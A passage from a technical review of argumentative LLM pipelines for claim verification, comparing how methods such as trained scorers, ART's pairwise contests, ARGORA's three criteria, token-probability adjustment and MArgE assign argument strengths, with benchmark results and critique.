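| Scorer trained on GPT-5 arguments, both phases | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| The same with ranking and consistency losses | 0.584 | 0.466 |
| Scorer trained on Qwen arguments, both phases | 0.588 | 0.415 |
| The same with ranking and consistency losses | 0.590 | 0.471 |
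| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on the same claims | 0.659 | 0.446 |

All the rows with arguments use the same arguments, written by an untrained Qwen3-8B, so the differences between these rows come only from the scores.

Giving every argument a score of 0.5 does much better than chance. The side with more arguments then wins. For example, three supporters against one attacker give a strength of 0.69, which counts as "true". The verdict therefore depends largely on how many arguments the model writes for each side. Using prompted scores instead added only three points on TFU and almost nothing on AVeriTeC.

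The best trained scorer beat prompted scores by nine points on TFU, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Priming alone reached only 0.588, so the gain came from training through the formula. This scorer also did best on separate validation claims, which makes it less likely that it leads only because it was the luckiest of several versions. The other three fully trained scorers were no better than prompting on TFU, but on AVeriTeC three of the four gained five to seven points.

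The advantage over direct answers is much less clear. The intervals for 0.677 and 0.635 overlap, and training the model on the same claims to answer directly gave 0.659. A version trained with reinforcement learning to answer directly had the highest balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC, 0.485, but reached only 0.592 on TFU.

Results with a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, were weaker. Accuracy rose from 0.492 with prompted scores to 0.517 with the best trained scorer on TFU, and from 0.364 to 0.404 on AVeriTeC. Direct answers were still more accurate on both, at 0.524 and 0.444.

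The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments, with a reward based on the claim's final strength. With prompted scores, this gave 0.591 on TFU and 0.426 on AVeriTeC. Adding this training to the most accurate TFU scorer lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.668. Training the argument writer took 11 to 19 hours on three GPUs, while the second phase of training the scorer took about ten minutes on similar hardware. These results favor training the scorer over training the argument writer.

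### Accurate verdicts from badly ranked arguments

Few studies of argumentative LLMs check the argument scores themselves, but this one did so in two ways. It measured how much the score varied across paraphrases of the same argument, using 150 sets. It also took 149 sets of four arguments with an expected order from strongest to weakest, and computed the rank correlation between that order and the scores.

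| Scorer | Variance across paraphrases | Rank agreement | TFU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.013 | 0.878 | 0.585 |
| Trained on GPT-5 arguments | 0.008 | 0.709 | 0.677 |
| The same with ranking and consistency losses | 0.006 | 0.921 | 0.584 |
| Trained on Qwen arguments | 0.007 | 0.525 | 0.588 |
| The same with ranking and consistency losses | 0.005 | 0.944 | 0.590 |

All the trained scorers gave more consistent scores across paraphrases than prompting did. A variance of 0.013 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.11, and 0.005 to about 0.07. Low variance is useful only if the scores still distinguish between arguments, since a scorer that gave every argument the same score would have no variance.

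The ranking results are more troubling. The scorer with the most accurate TFU verdicts had an average correlation of 0.709, while prompted scores reached 0.878. With four arguments, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so this scorer's typical ranking was worse than one with a single such swap. Training with the ranking and consistency losses raised its agreement to 0.921 but lowered its accuracy to 0.584. A scorer can therefore give accurate verdicts and still score arguments poorly, so developers cannot use claim labels alone to judge whether the scores are fit to show to users.

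A likely reason is that the scorer, like a prompted model, can give a low score to every argument supporting a claim it recognises as false. The verdict would then be right, but the differences in score between arguments on the same side would mean little. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The expected order also came from language models, not people. GPT-5 wrote each set in descending order of quality, and the researchers kept a set only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered that order twice from shuffled lists. This filter removes disputed cases and probably makes the test easier than ranking real arguments. The training sets for the ranking loss were made the same way, so scorers trained with it may have partly learned how GPT-5 writes a deliberately weak argument.

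The drop in accuracy may be avoidable. After the researchers retrained them with quadratic energy in place of DF-QuAD, the scorers reached 0.680 on TFU with the ranking and consistency losses and 0.681 without them.

### Contests between supporters and attackers

A single score requires the judge to place an argument on an absolute scale. It may be easier to say which of two arguments is stronger, and Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, use such comparisons to adjust the scores. The name stands for adaptive reasoning trees, and the method works as follows:

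1. A judge model states a score $\tau_i$ for each argument, as in the original pipeline.
2. The judge compares every supporter of a claim with every attacker and picks the more persuasive one, or calls a tie.
3. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from paired contests, gives each argument a strength $\theta_i$. It assumes that argument $a$ beats argument $b$ with probability

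$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{\theta_a}{\theta_a+\theta_b}$$

4. The method scales the strengths to add up to 1 and blends them with the stated scores:

$$\tau_i'=(1-\lambda)\,\tau_i+\lambda\,\theta_i$$

5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength from the new scores.

At depth 2, the same steps also apply to the arguments about each argument.

The main experiments use $\lambda=0.5$. With one argument on each side, there is one contest, and the winner gets a strength of 1 and the loser gets 0. If both arguments start at 0.8, they end at 0.9 and 0.4. If the winner starts at 0.1 and the loser at 0.9, they end at 0.55 and 0.45. The contest therefore determines which argument ends ahead, and the stated scores affect only the size of the lead. This separates arguments whose stated scores are tied or close together, but one wrong comparison can reverse a large, correct difference in stated scores.

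The scaling can lower arguments' scores just because there are more of them. Four equally persuasive arguments each have a strength of 0.25, so if they all started at 0.9, blending lowers them to 0.575 even though there is no evidence that they are weak.

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the contests and gives the original argumentative LLM, so this comparison isolates the change in scores. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on claims from the same three sources as the original experiments. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three datasets for four models that wrote the arguments.

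| Judge | Stated scores only | With contests |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the arguments | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9% | 67.6% |

Contests improved accuracy with either judge, but switching the judge to Llama 3.3 70B improved it more, by 6.6 points even without contests. A developer who has a stronger model should therefore first use it to score the arguments, and then test whether contests improve accuracy further.

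The judge did even better without any arguments. When Wadhwa and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B directly whether the claims were true, it was right on 76.0% of the medical claims, 81.0% of those from StrategyQA and 81.6% of those from TruthfulQA. ART, with the same model writing and judging the arguments, was right on 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4%.

Larger trees did not help. Using two arguments per side requires four contests per claim instead of one, but it raised average accuracy across all five argument writers only from 69.0% to 69.1%. At depth 2, ART was worse than stated scores alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 9 points on average. The paper's text nevertheless describes ART as better than the original method in larger trees too.

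Another result suggests that the comparison is not perfectly controlled. When the claim has a neutral score of 0.5, each side has one argument and there are no ties, contest strengths alone should give the same verdicts as blending, because the same argument scores higher either way. But when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own arguments on TruthfulQA claims, accuracy was 52.8% with contest strengths alone and 68.2% with blending. Ties, separate runs or a claim score other than 0.5 could explain this gap.

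### Averaging three criteria

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, keep absolute scores but split the question into parts. In their system, several models act as experts and propose answers to a question. The experts then support or attack each answer in a tree of up to three layers, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. A coordinating model rates every argument from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

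- Task relevance is how directly it addresses the question.
- Evidence support is how far it gives reasons, mechanisms or evidence for what it says.
- Logical soundness is whether it is coherent and free of contradictions.

The base score is the average of the three ratings. Jin and colleagues noticed that models often gave extreme scores of 0 or 1, or scored almost everything above 0.8. In their prompt, they therefore rule out 0 and 1, set 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument, and tell the model to expect most scores to be between 0.30 and 0.70.

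The lower range matters because DF-QuAD barely separates two sides that each have several high-scoring arguments. The combined strength of four supporters at 0.9 exceeds that of four attackers at 0.8 by only 0.0015, but the gap would be 0.037 if the scores were 0.6 and 0.5. However, the instruction could simply make scores cluster around 0.5 instead of 0.9, which would not help to separate good arguments from bad ones.

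Three ratings show a user more clearly why an argument scored badly, but their average can hide a serious flaw. An argument rated 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for soundness and 0.2 for evidence still averages 0.67. None of the three criteria directly measures whether the argument is true, so a coherent argument with a detailed but false explanation could score well on all three. An argument's relevance to the question also differs from its relevance to the argument it supports or attacks.

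With three GPT-4o mini experts, ARGORA was more accurate than any of its baselines on four of seven benchmarks, equal to the best on one and slightly worse on two. The baselines were single answers and majority votes by the same model. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where ARGORA scored 0.882 and the best baseline scored 0.826. These figures combine the effects of the scoring, the discussion and the argument trees, so they do not show whether three criteria are better than one.

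Jin and colleagues also compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer that won after DF-QuAD combined the arguments. When the experts disagreed, combining the arguments corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks. This is evidence for weighing the surrounding arguments, but it does not test the scoring method, because both answers depend on the same base scores.

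### Adjusting stated scores with token probabilities

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, score arguments that a model extracts from the text of a debate. They start with a prompted score $\tau_i^p$ and adjust it by how predictable the argument is. The model computes the average log-probability of the argument's words given the debate up to that point. The method then rescales these averages so that the least predictable argument in the debate has $m_i=0$ and the most predictable has $m_i=1$. The base score is

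$$\tau_i=\tau_i^p\,(1+m_i-\bar m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the rescaled values, and any result above 1 becomes 1. An argument with a prompted score of 0.8 and a predictability 0.2 above average therefore gets 0.96.

In ten debates with about ten arguments each, prompted scores from Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The adjusted scores had almost the same average, 0.74, but a standard deviation of 0.25. Alfano and colleagues consider the wider spread more meaningful. The comparison changes only the scores and does not test whether the adjusted ones are more accurate. The method would also produce a wider spread from uninformative numbers, because it always stretches $m_i$ over the full range from 0 to 1.

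An argument's predictability is also a doubtful sign of its strength. In a debate about a carbon tax, the score for an argument about "the immediate economic reality for the people of Birmingham" fell from 0.9 to 0.40. The place name may have made the argument harder to predict, but that doesn't make it weaker. The scores for two other arguments rose from 0.8 to exactly 1, where some formulas behave oddly.

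The method also gives each support or attack its own strength, which could help separate an argument's relevance from its truth. For a pair of arguments, the model assigns probabilities to "attack", "support" and "unrelated". The relation's strength is the probability of the chosen type minus the total for the other two, so a probability of 0.75 gives a strength of 0.5. An argument with a score of 0.8 then contributes only 0.4 to the argument it supports or attacks.

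An indirect check favored token probabilities over prompting. Speakers should rarely attack their own arguments, and such self-attacks made up 7% of the attacks detected with token probabilities and 18% of those detected with prompting. Alfano and colleagues did not compare the relation strengths with human judgements.

### Scores from several models

In MArgE, Ng and colleagues use three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write the arguments and GPT-4o mini to score them. They prompt GPT-4o mini to consider relevance, factuality and ambiguity and to pick one of seven labels from "certain" to "uncertain", which a fixed table converts to a number. A separate scorer may be less biased toward the arguments because it did not write them. In one of the paper's examples, two obviously made-up arguments get 0.05 each and barely affect the verdict.

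MArgE can merge similar arguments from different models before scoring them. This matters because DF-QuAD treats every argument as separate evidence, so three versions of one argument, each scored 0.6, combine to 0.94 even though the second and third add no new evidence.

Ng and colleagues report that MArgE can significantly outperform GPT-4o mini, multi-model debates and ensembles of argumentative LLMs. The comparison with the ensembles is the most controlled because each ensemble writes and scores arguments the same way as MArgE, but keeps one tree per model and takes a majority vote on the verdicts. An advantage over the ensembles is therefore evidence for merging the trees, not for how GPT-4o mini scores the arguments.

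Forecasting needs a different approach because the models may rely on different evidence. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) treats a prediction as a claim to verify. Two or three agents each build and score their own argument tree, and some retrieve outside sources for it. The system then merges similar arguments that support or attack the same thing, and takes the average or maximum of their base scores.

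In the paper's worked example, two agents give similar attacking arguments scores of 0.2 and 0.7. The merged argument gets 0.45 with the average and would get 0.7 with the maximum. Without merging, DF-QuAD would combine the two scores to 0.76. The average lets a sceptical agent lower an inflated score, while the maximum keeps the highest score. Neither method can raise the merged score above the highest one given, so if two agents independently give 0.7, the merged argument still gets 0.7.

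Gorur and colleagues tested the system with six base models on two forecasting datasets. They found that combining evidence from several agents can improve accuracy, especially with three agents. Each added agent brings new arguments, and sometimes new sources, along with its scores, so the improvement could come from better evidence even if the scores are no more reliable.
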